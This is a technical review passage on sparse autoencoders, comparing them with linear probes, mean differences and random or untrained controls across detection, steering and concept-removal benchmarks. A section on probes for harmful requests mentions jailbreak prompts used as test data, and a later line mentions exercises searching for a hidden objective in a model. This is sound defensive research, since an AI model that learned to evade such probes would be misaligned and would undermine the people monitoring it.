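In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues measured in degrees how much an SAE's reconstruction error changed a network's predictions. The network, PolarBERT, estimates the direction of a neutrino from light pulses that detectors record in Antarctic ice. It summarises each event in 256 numbers. They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries, with an average of 16 latents active per event. The SAE explained 99.4% of the variance. Replacing each summary with its reconstruction moved the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when they replaced every summary with the mean.

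The latents identified for properties such as event brightness and detector signal quality held up on new events and in SAEs trained from other seeds. Yet removing or overwriting them, singly or in groups, left the predicted direction essentially unchanged. The prediction was most sensitive to an axis for which the researchers could find no simple physical name. Reconstruction errors cannot explain these results, because the dictionary reproduces the network's output so closely.

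The named latents did help predict how large the error in the direction would be. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second output on the same summaries to make this prediction, and it depended on latents for brightness and signal quality. When they kept the 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors, the median error was 3.2°, compared with 20.2° when they selected events by the best single detector measurement.

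## Linear probes and mean differences against sparse autoencoders on labelled tasks

When labelled examples of a concept are available, the difference in means and the linear probe are alternatives to an SAE. Both use the labels to compute a direction for that concept, whereas the SAE learned its directions before anyone specified the concept. The two linear methods also produce different directions from each other, and a direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one for steering.

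### Three directions from the same data

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with mean $(1,0)$ for inputs that have a concept and $(-1,0)$ for inputs that don't. The two classes are equally common, and the activations in each class are normally distributed with the covariance matrix $C$ from earlier sections, in which each coordinate has variance 2 and the covariance between them is 1.

The difference in means is $(2,0)$, which points along $(1,0)$. The best linear classifier again has weights proportional to $(2,-1)$, as in the first section, and so points 27° away from the difference in means. PCA ignores the labels and works on the pooled data, whose covariance also includes the spread between the two class means:

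$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its first principal component is proportional to $(1, 0.62)$, which is 32° from the difference in means, on the other side. The table gives each direction's AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and the step along it that raises the first coordinate by 2.

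| Method | Direction | AUROC | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | $(2,-1)$ | 0.88 | $(2,-1)$ |
| Difference in means | $(1,0)$ | 0.84 | $(2,0)$ |
| First principal component | $(1,0.62)$ | 0.76 | $(2,1.24)$ |

The classifier detects best because it cancels noise that the two measurements share. If we shuffled each measurement separately within each class, they would no longer share noise, and the best classifier would point along $(1,0)$ too.

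The difference in means is the better choice for steering. Adding $(2,0)$ to every input without the concept gives them exactly the same distribution as inputs with it. Adding $(2,-1)$ also lowers the second measurement, which is unrelated to the concept. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, note the same problem in image models, where a classifier's weights filter a signal rather than represent it.

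This advantage of the difference in means depends on the classes differing only in the concept. If the smiling faces in a collection are more often female than the other faces, the difference in means for smiling also partly encodes gender.

### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, an athlete plays basketball, or one sentence implies another. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B, took the activation vector at the last token in layer 20, and trained probes to predict the answer. They repeated their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

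They built an SAE probe as follows:

1. Encode each activation vector with an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.
2. Keep the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between the two classes, with $k$ set to 16 or 128.
3. Train a logistic regression on those latents alone.

The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all using the original activation vectors.

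Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful latents is less likely to overfit. They therefore trained probes on as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. They also tested the probes on texts that differed systematically from the training texts.

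To measure what SAEs add, one study simulated a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data and applies it to the test data. The simulation was run with and without SAE probes among the methods. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. In the harder conditions, the researcher picked an SAE probe on up to 40 tasks, but the average still did not improve.

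The simulation somewhat disadvantages any newly added method. Each of the six SAE probes added to the candidates gives the researcher another chance to pick a method that did well on the validation data by luck, particularly when there are few examples. Selection noise cannot be the whole explanation, though, because SAE probes also scored lower on average than plain logistic regression in direct comparisons on all four kinds of difficult data.

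One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" after training on English texts. A single latent reached an AUROC of 0.99 on new English texts but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was inactive on the French phrase. It also activated much more weakly in other languages than in English. The latent represented the English phrase rather than the concept, and the two could not be told apart in the English training data.

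Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They took each latent's highest value across the text, which helps when the evidence is scattered over many tokens. They did the same for the baseline, taking the highest value of each coordinate of the activation vector. This summarises activations poorly, because a concept usually lies along a combination of coordinates, and their highest values may come from different tokens.

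Kantamneni and colleagues repeated this comparison on 60 of their datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across the text raised the SAE probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% against baselines that used only the last token. The win rate fell to 8.7% when they added a linear probe that learns which tokens to attend to, so most of the apparent gain had come from using the whole text.

Better SAEs might still change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

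### Harmful requests and a dispute over baselines

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied a single task in more depth. They trained probes to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, using about 4,000 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request) of kinds absent from the training data. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

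The linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the shifted test set. The best single SAE latent did worse. Sparse probes that combined five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the shifted ones, although the team had predicted it would drop less.

The researchers suspected that the SAEs had seen too few real conversations, so they trained them further on chat data. This improved the SAE probes but didn't close the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for new prompts from the training distribution, but 0.048 lower for shifted prompts. The information missing from the reconstructions therefore mattered most on shifted prompts, where the SAE was expected to have an advantage.

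The two-dimensional example illustrates the team's original expectation that a probe restricted to the right concept would generalise better. The classifier along $(2,-1)$ beats the concept's own direction, $(1,0)$, only because the two measurements share noise. If their correlation changes sign in new data, the classifier's AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.78, while that of $(1,0)$ stays at 0.84. In the harmful-request data, either the linear probe did not rely much on such accidental correlations or the SAE's latents relied on them more.

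The team gave SAE research lower priority in response to these and other negative results. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to part of the reasoning. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a claim that is not specific to SAEs.

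Marks also separated two conclusions that people draw from a strong baseline. One is that the SAE's earlier success was less impressive than it seemed, since an easier method can match it. The other is that fewer tasks need interpretability. Neither means that the SAE has become worse at describing activations. The example supports him on this point, because even someone who knew the concept's true direction exactly would detect the concept less well than the classifier on unshifted data, at 0.84 against 0.88.

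One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the gap still counts against SAEs, because detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. If the model has a concept of harmful intent, the SAE missed it. If it has no such concept, a list of its concepts is less useful for this purpose than people had hoped. Both sides have a point, because the results are good evidence against using current SAEs as detectors when labels are available, but only weak evidence about whether their latents describe activations accurately.

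### Steering in AxBench

Steering is a harder test, because the direction must change what the model writes. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detection and steering on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had at least one SAE latent that supposedly represented it.

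For each concept, another language model wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and 72 ordinary responses served as negative examples. The detection test also included texts that used related words in a different sense. In the steering test, each method had to make the model work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: how well it included the concept ($c$), whether it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

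$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer rated 0 on any count scores 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for each concept by training it to detect the concept and steer the model at the same time. LoRA fine-tunes a model through small added weight matrices, and LoReFT learns small edits to the model's activations.

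| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

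Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts per layer.

The difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering, as the two-dimensional example predicts. A classifier that only counted words reached a detection score of 0.914, so the detection scores provide little evidence about concepts in any deep sense.

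For SAEs, detection depended most on which latent was chosen. When Wu and colleagues picked latents using the training labels instead of the published descriptions, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore contained much better latents for these concepts than the ones chosen by description. But picking latents this way slightly lowered the steering score, so the best latent for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering towards it.

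The steering scores are low in absolute terms. An answer that avoids a 0 on all three counts scores at least 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at most 17% of its steered answers did so. For the difference in means, the limit is 24%. The difference in means beat the SAE on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, so its lead was far from uniform. For every method, stronger steering made answers follow the instructions less well.

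Despite these low scores, a good steering direction can exist that none of the simpler methods find. ReFT-r1 also adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations, and it scored 0.543. It learns that vector by training on the model's output, whereas the difference in means only compares activations.

### Choosing better latents

AxBench may have paired SAE latents with the wrong concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reversed the procedure by first looking for latents that matched human labels well and then asking for those concepts. Their labels were the tags that users attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums.

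For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted that a tag applied when that share exceeded a threshold. They scored these predictions against the real tags, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, and removed latents with little influence on the model's output. They then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

With these pairs, steering with a single latent in Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score of about 0.6 that Wu and colleagues had published, and roughly matched it on several of the 11 forums. It far exceeded the published score for the difference in means, although prompting still did better. One of the two layers and four of the forums were not used to tune the procedure, so fitting its settings to the test does not fully explain the improvement.

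Jørgensen and Hansen say that one of their changes from AxBench was to choose a separate steering strength for each latent. But in AxBench, Wu and colleagues had also chosen the strength separately for each concept, so this can't explain much of the improvement. The choice of latents and labels matters more. When Jørgensen and Hansen sampled 100 latents at random and used the latents' published descriptions, they got scores close to those in AxBench.

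In this result, only the dictionary of 131,072 directions was learned without labels. Human tags determined which directions to use and what to call them, and the language model that judged the answers determined how strongly to apply each one. The pipeline shows that an SAE contains some directions that steer well towards concepts people care about. It does not show that an SAE will contain one for a concept chosen in advance, which is closer to what AxBench measured.

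The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because the published score was measured on different concepts and layers. Prompting also improved on the new labels, so some of them were probably easier to work into an answer. A direct test would compute the difference in means for the same Stack Exchange tags and tune its strength in the same way. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run this test, so their title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines remains unproven.

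### One latent against a mean activation difference

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tested both methods on the same tasks, with mixed results. Xie ran the same prompts with and without an instruction such as "answer in lower case", then averaged the change in activations to get the mean difference. From the same pairs, Xie chose an SAE latent by looking for those that were often among the most active with the instruction but not without it. Xie then used each method to steer the model without giving it the instruction.

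The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B produced the required format, in percent.

| Format | Mean difference | Best single latent | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON (a structured data format) | 97.6 | 43.9 | – |
| Lower case | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 |
| Upper case | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 |

The mean difference and the SAE method were about equally good at making the model answer in a given language. The SAE method failed when the instruction was to include a particular word, because almost the same latents were active with and without the instruction. A mean difference can still capture an effect made up of small changes in many latents.

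On arithmetic word problems, steering with the single latent usually worked better than steering with the mean difference. Gemma-2-9B solved 70.8% of SVAMP problems when steered with the latent, 56.0% with the mean difference, and 64.7% without steering. On GSM8K, another collection, the mean difference did better, with 58.7% against 52.2%. Xie ran each experiment once, so small differences mean little.

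Adding one word to the prompt produces most of the arithmetic gains from steering. The mean difference made Gemma-2-9B begin its answers with "First", and the SAE latent had much the same effect as appending "to". When Xie added these words to the prompt instead of steering, the model solved about as many GSM8K problems. Both directions seem to work mainly by getting the model to start explaining.

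### Removing concepts from image representations

Language models make it hard to judge steering, because another model has to grade the text. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoided this by removing concepts from the final representation of image models and measuring the accuracy of a classifier that uses it. They took each representation $h$ and subtracted its component along a concept direction $v$ of length 1:

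$$\bar h = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

One of their datasets was CelebA, the celebrity portraits from earlier sections. They found directions for 39 attributes, such as smiling, and removed each in turn from photographs that lacked the attribute. Since the attribute was already absent, removing its direction should not have made a classifier that predicts gender less accurate. They call any loss of accuracy collateral damage.

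Another test used watermarks, such as "husky" written across a photograph of a cat, which can mislead an image classifier. Removing the direction for the watermark should restore the classifier's accuracy. Zaigrajew and colleagues had the original photographs, so they could measure how much of the lost accuracy returned. The results below are for the image model DINOv2 on CelebA and SigLIP on watermarks. "Selected SAE latents" combines 16 latents with weights from a logistic regression, and "weighted SAE latents" weights latents by how well each separates the classes on its own.

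| Method | CelebA AUROC | CelebA damage (points) | Recovered, "husky" on cats | Recovered, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.02 | 61% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.35 | 51% | 34% |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 89% | 81% |
| Selected SAE latents | 0.85 | 0.42 | 35% | 34% |
| Weighted SAE latents | 0.81 | 0.01 | 76% | 34% |

A linear support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained two nonlinear classifiers, and both matched the two linear ones, with an AUROC of 0.88 on CelebA and 0.91 on photographs of skin lesions. On these representations, a curved boundary does not improve detection, so a nonlinear code has no extra accuracy to gain.

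The CelebA results appear to contradict the idea that a difference in means is better for intervening, probably because the attributes are correlated. Women in these photographs wear lipstick far more often than men, so the mean difference for lipstick also contains a good deal of information about gender, and removing it takes away information the gender classifier uses. On average, each attribute's mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the most similar mean difference among the other attributes, compared with 0.17 for the support vector machine directions.

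Low collateral damage does not show that a concept was removed, however, because removing a direction that has no effect also does no damage. In the two-dimensional example, removing $(1,0)$ leaves no difference between the class means, while removing the classifier's direction leaves enough of the concept to detect it with an AUROC of 0.65. The watermark results fit this, because removing the difference in means recovered far more accuracy than removing a classifier's direction.

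The same caution applies to the weighted SAE latents, which did the least damage on CelebA. Their direction for each attribute was almost identical to the direction for at least one other attribute (the cosine rounds to 1.00), so they can hardly be removing each attribute precisely.

When Zaigrajew and colleagues added noise or blur to images, nearly every method detected the corruption perfectly, but removing the best direction recovered only 7% of the accuracy lost to noise and 19% of that lost to blur. Blur destroys detail that subtracting a direction cannot restore, even if the direction identifies every blurred image.

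### Finding concepts without a label for them

Linear probes and mean differences can only detect concepts that researchers have already chosen to label. The best argument for SAEs is that they can help researchers find concepts they hadn't thought to look for. Both detection studies contain examples of this.

When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues began work on harmful requests, they listed the latents that differed most between the harmful and harmless training prompts. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and similar flaws before running their comparison, and the corrections also helped the linear probe. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

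Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human-written and machine-written texts. A latent that responded mainly to full stops separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, because machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. They used another latent to find ungrammatical sentences that annotators had marked as correct in a well-known grammar dataset. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels.

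However, a linear probe could reveal the same problems. Kantamneni and colleagues applied their probe for machine-written text to 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Their grammar probe also identified mislabelled sentences. They ran these baselines after the SAE had revealed the problems, so the results show that a probe can find such flaws, but not that a researcher using only a probe would have looked for them.

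One advantage of the SAE over this baseline is that it gives a separate latent for each cue it has learned, so researchers can examine the cues one by one. A probe combines every useful cue into a single direction, so a strong cue can hide weaker ones when people read the highest-scoring texts. In all these examples, researchers still started from two labelled groups of texts, though what they discovered had no label.

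Discovery also depends on accurate descriptions. One latent separated Italian places from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but it was automatically described as responding to names of researchers and scientific authors. The description of Xie's upper-case latent mentioned rules in user agreements. Someone who searched the descriptions for "Italy" or "capital letters" would have missed both latents.

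A fair test of discovery would compare SAEs with clustering, PCA and a language model that reads the texts and proposes differences. A member of the DeepMind team now places SAEs among ordinary unsupervised methods such as clustering, and considers it unclear whether they generate better hypotheses than methods that never look inside the model. Marks reported that when teams searched for a hidden objective in a language model as an exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. None of these studies gave one group of people an SAE and another group a simpler tool and counted the problems each group found, so the claim that SAEs are better at discovery rests on examples.

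Marks sees more value in another use of SAEs, removing a cue that researchers know about but cannot isolate with labels. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies on their gender. If every training example has the same link between gender and profession, no labelled data separate the two, and neither a probe nor a mean difference can find a direction for gender alone. A person can still read the descriptions of the SAE latents that the classifier depends on and switch off those about gender. This worked, but so did deleting gendered words from the biographies. Marks concludes that the task was easier than expected, and he is now less confident that the method will work on more complicated cases.

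## Tests against random, untrained and synthetic controls

Marks proposes reading the descriptions of latents and switching some off, which works only if the descriptions reflect something the SAE has learned. The usual evidence that they do is a high score on autointerpretation or a benchmark. Researchers can check this evidence with a null test, in which they remove what the score should measure and compute the score again. If the score stays high, it was not evidence of what they removed.

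Suppose each of an SAE's 73,728 latents had an independent 50% chance of being on for any given text. Each latent would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels on ten texts, so about 72 latents would match them perfectly. A researcher who picked the best latent would see 100% accuracy and could probably find a plausible interpretation for it. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would give 100% again, which would show that the original match could be due to chance. Testing the chosen latent on new texts would also reveal this, because its accuracy would fall to about 50%.

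How informative a null test is depends on what its control removes. Shuffling labels breaks every link between the latents and the concept. Fixing half of an SAE at random values removes what that half would have learned, but the other half can still adapt. Randomising the language model removes everything the model learned but leaves the text, which has much structure of its own. A control that leaves too much in place can score well even when the metric is sound.

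### Planted features

The most direct test uses artificial activations with known features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each input by adding about 20 of them, with strengths that varied around 1. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They then looked for features whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a decoder column. Chance would not produce such a match, because the nearest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.35.

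The tests covered four designs, including TopK. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on active latents to a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the input several times, using a larger portion of its dictionary each time, which pushes general features into the first latents.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, the rarest features appeared in about 3 inputs per million and the most common in about 6 per hundred. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

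These percentages give equal weight to rare and common features. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE can therefore describe much of a typical input while missing most of the features, but such an SAE is of little use for finding rare concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and added structure that real concepts are likely to have. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

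F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present), measured how well each latent detected its closest feature. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Probes therefore beat SAEs even when every feature is linear, so their lead on real activations doesn't require nonlinear features.

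In the same benchmark, the matching pursuit SAE reconstructs best but recovers features poorly. It selects latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by packing them into fewer dimensions, this SAE explained more variance but recovered the features less well, because it was using the overlap to reduce its error.

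The ranking of SAE designs is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark, and Matryoshka came last in feature recovery, whereas it came first among the designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. The two teams measured recovery differently and may have trained their SAEs differently. We should therefore read the 7–9% as a result for particular training runs, not a fixed limit of three designs.

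### Frozen dictionaries

Nobody can count recovered features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had partly random weights:

- In the frozen decoder, every decoder column keeps its random starting direction, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, so the SAE learns only its activation thresholds and its decoder.
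- In the soft-frozen decoder, the columns start at random and may turn during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They measured explained variance and three other scores. For autointerpretation, a language model used a latent's description to judge which of 100 text passages activated that latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing scores 0.5. For sparse probing, a classifier is trained on a few selected latents, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. Guessing scores 0.5 here too.

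The last score comes from RAVEL, a benchmark for editing facts. The autoencoder encodes a word such as "Paris", and a trained mask selects which of its latents to replace with their values for "Tokyo". The language model should then place Paris in Japan while still stating that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended attribute and at leaving the others unchanged.

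The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Autointerpretation | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

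Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match fully trained SAEs, but no single control comes close on every measure. The near-ties they highlight are for the frozen decoder on probing with one latent, and for the soft-frozen decoder on autointerpretation and RAVEL. Both fully frozen versions do clearly worse than trained SAEs on reconstruction and editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a column to turn by 37°. If its starting direction is $r$, training can move it to

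$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to $r$, so any latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature. The best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability below $10^{-300}$ of lying within 37° of any starting direction. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed without meaningful directions. But the calculation shows only that a latent is very unlikely to reach a cosine of 0.8 with a feature, and a cosine of 0.6 may be enough to score well. Their data suggest that small turns improve the scores substantially. Random columns that could turn by only 18° gave an explained variance of 0.69 and a RAVEL score of 0.68, compared with 0.43 and 0.56 when the same kind of columns could not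 turn.

The frozen decoder is a poor control for probing and autointerpretation because both depend on when a latent is active, which its encoder can still learn. The frozen encoder is a better control. Only about 30% of its latents had an autointerpretation score above 0.7, while fully trained latents averaged 0.90, so the learned encoder contributes a lot to how well people can describe latents. In single-latent probing, however, the frozen encoder scored 0.64, which is 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 above guessing for the trained SAE. The frozen encoder's patterns of activity are random, but with so many latents to choose from, some will track a concept by accident.

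The frozen versions also scored close to the trained SAE on RAVEL in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, but these results are uninformative. Every SAE in these tests, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at changing the target attribute and succeed at leaving the others alone.

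Across all models, layers and controls, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each comparison used three seeds, too few to treat the remaining cases as ties. The experiments are good evidence that much of a benchmark score can come from random parts, but not that a random dictionary is as good as a learned one. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of evaluation methods.

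### Untrained networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting point and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one set of copies, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

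To score each description, a language model judged whether highlighted tokens in a text fitted it. In Pythia-6.9B, descriptions of latents from the trained and randomised models had similar scores, while those from the noise condition scored near chance. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

The descriptions themselves may be accurate. A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activations, and an SAE can learn one latent per token. "Active on the word 'however'" is then a correct description that is easy to confirm. Heap and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

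$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$, in the texts that most activate the latent. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise.

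The noise condition had consistently high entropy even though its latents represented nothing, so entropy alone does not measure abstraction. A latent that responds to many different tokens and has an accurate description is better evidence of learned structure than a latent with only one of these properties.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs fit random networks well. First, the inputs may already be sparse combinations of features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer with random weights $W$ then outputs $WDz$, which has the same sparse features in new directions. Second, random networks may create sparsity themselves. In a toy experiment, the outputs of a random two-layer network were about equally easy to encode sparsely whether its inputs were sparse combinations or Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

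Trained and random models do not always give similar results. In the smallest Pythia models, latents from randomised copies scored noticeably lower than those from the trained models. Earlier researchers had also found that autointerpretation distinguished trained from random single-layer networks, and that SAEs extracted far more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

### Features of the data or of the model

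A latent that appears only in a trained network may still play no part in that network's computation. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations, which are patterns that summarise them well. These can differ from features of the model, which are the ones the model uses in its later computations. The argument applies to PCA and individual neurons as well as SAEs.

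Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the rest of the network uses only the second. The first principal component lies along the first coordinate and explains 90% of the variance, but changing it has no effect on the output. It might track a real property of the text, such as sentence length, left over from an earlier layer. Representing it would also reduce an SAE's loss, because the loss penalizes reconstruction error whether or not the network uses that coordinate.

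The gradient of the output contains the missing information because it shows how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Here it always points along the second coordinate, so PCA on the gradients would find the direction that affects the output. A reader of the post reported that this worked on one of the post's toy examples.

In the discussion of *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, several readers objected that researchers can already test whether a feature matters by changing it and watching the output. The post's defenders replied that anyone who needs the network's later computations to find its features has already accepted the post's argument. They also doubted that interventions could distinguish a true feature from a similar direction. Moving along a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to the true one still shifts the true feature 80% as far, which supports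 their doubt. The same effect may also help explain the soft-frozen SAEs' high RAVEL scores.

Another objection was that knowing which concepts the activations contain is useful even if the model combines them differently. A defender answered that the raw coordinates of the activation vector also contain all the information, in an inconvenient form. The objection is still reasonable for someone who wants to monitor a concept, since detecting it requires only that the activations carry the information, but it is weaker for someone who wants to explain how the network reached its answer. One of the defenders agreed that the argument is not decisive.

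If the same latent appears in an untrained network with random weights, the network did not need training to produce it. But a latent that appears only after training may still be one that later layers never use.

### Agreement between seeds

If an SAE finds the features a model really has, a second SAE trained from another random seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs that saw the same data in the same order. They matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

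SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones, which fits earlier reports of over 90% agreement for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of eight other training runs. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would be unmatched. An SAE therefore seems to have a stable core and a large group of latents that appear in few other runs. Frequently active latents were usually, but not always, in the core.

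Many of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Such a latent may describe the activations correctly, but its absence from another run shows that the dictionary is one of several workable choices, as the theory of sparse coding allows. We therefore cannot treat either dictionary as a complete list of the model's features.

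These results also limit what we can conclude from the planted features. TopK recovered 99.9% of equally common planted features, so two runs on that data would have learned almost the same features. On real activations, TopK SAEs agreed less from run to run than ReLU SAEs did. Real activations must therefore differ from the simple synthetic data in some way that affects training.

Agreement between SAEs, or between repeated runs of a method, can also be misleading. In the Gemma Scope collection, SAEs for neighbouring layers have similar latents, but Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so some of the similarity may come from the shared seed. PCA gives the same result every time it is run on the same data, yet in many language models its first component mainly captures massive activations.

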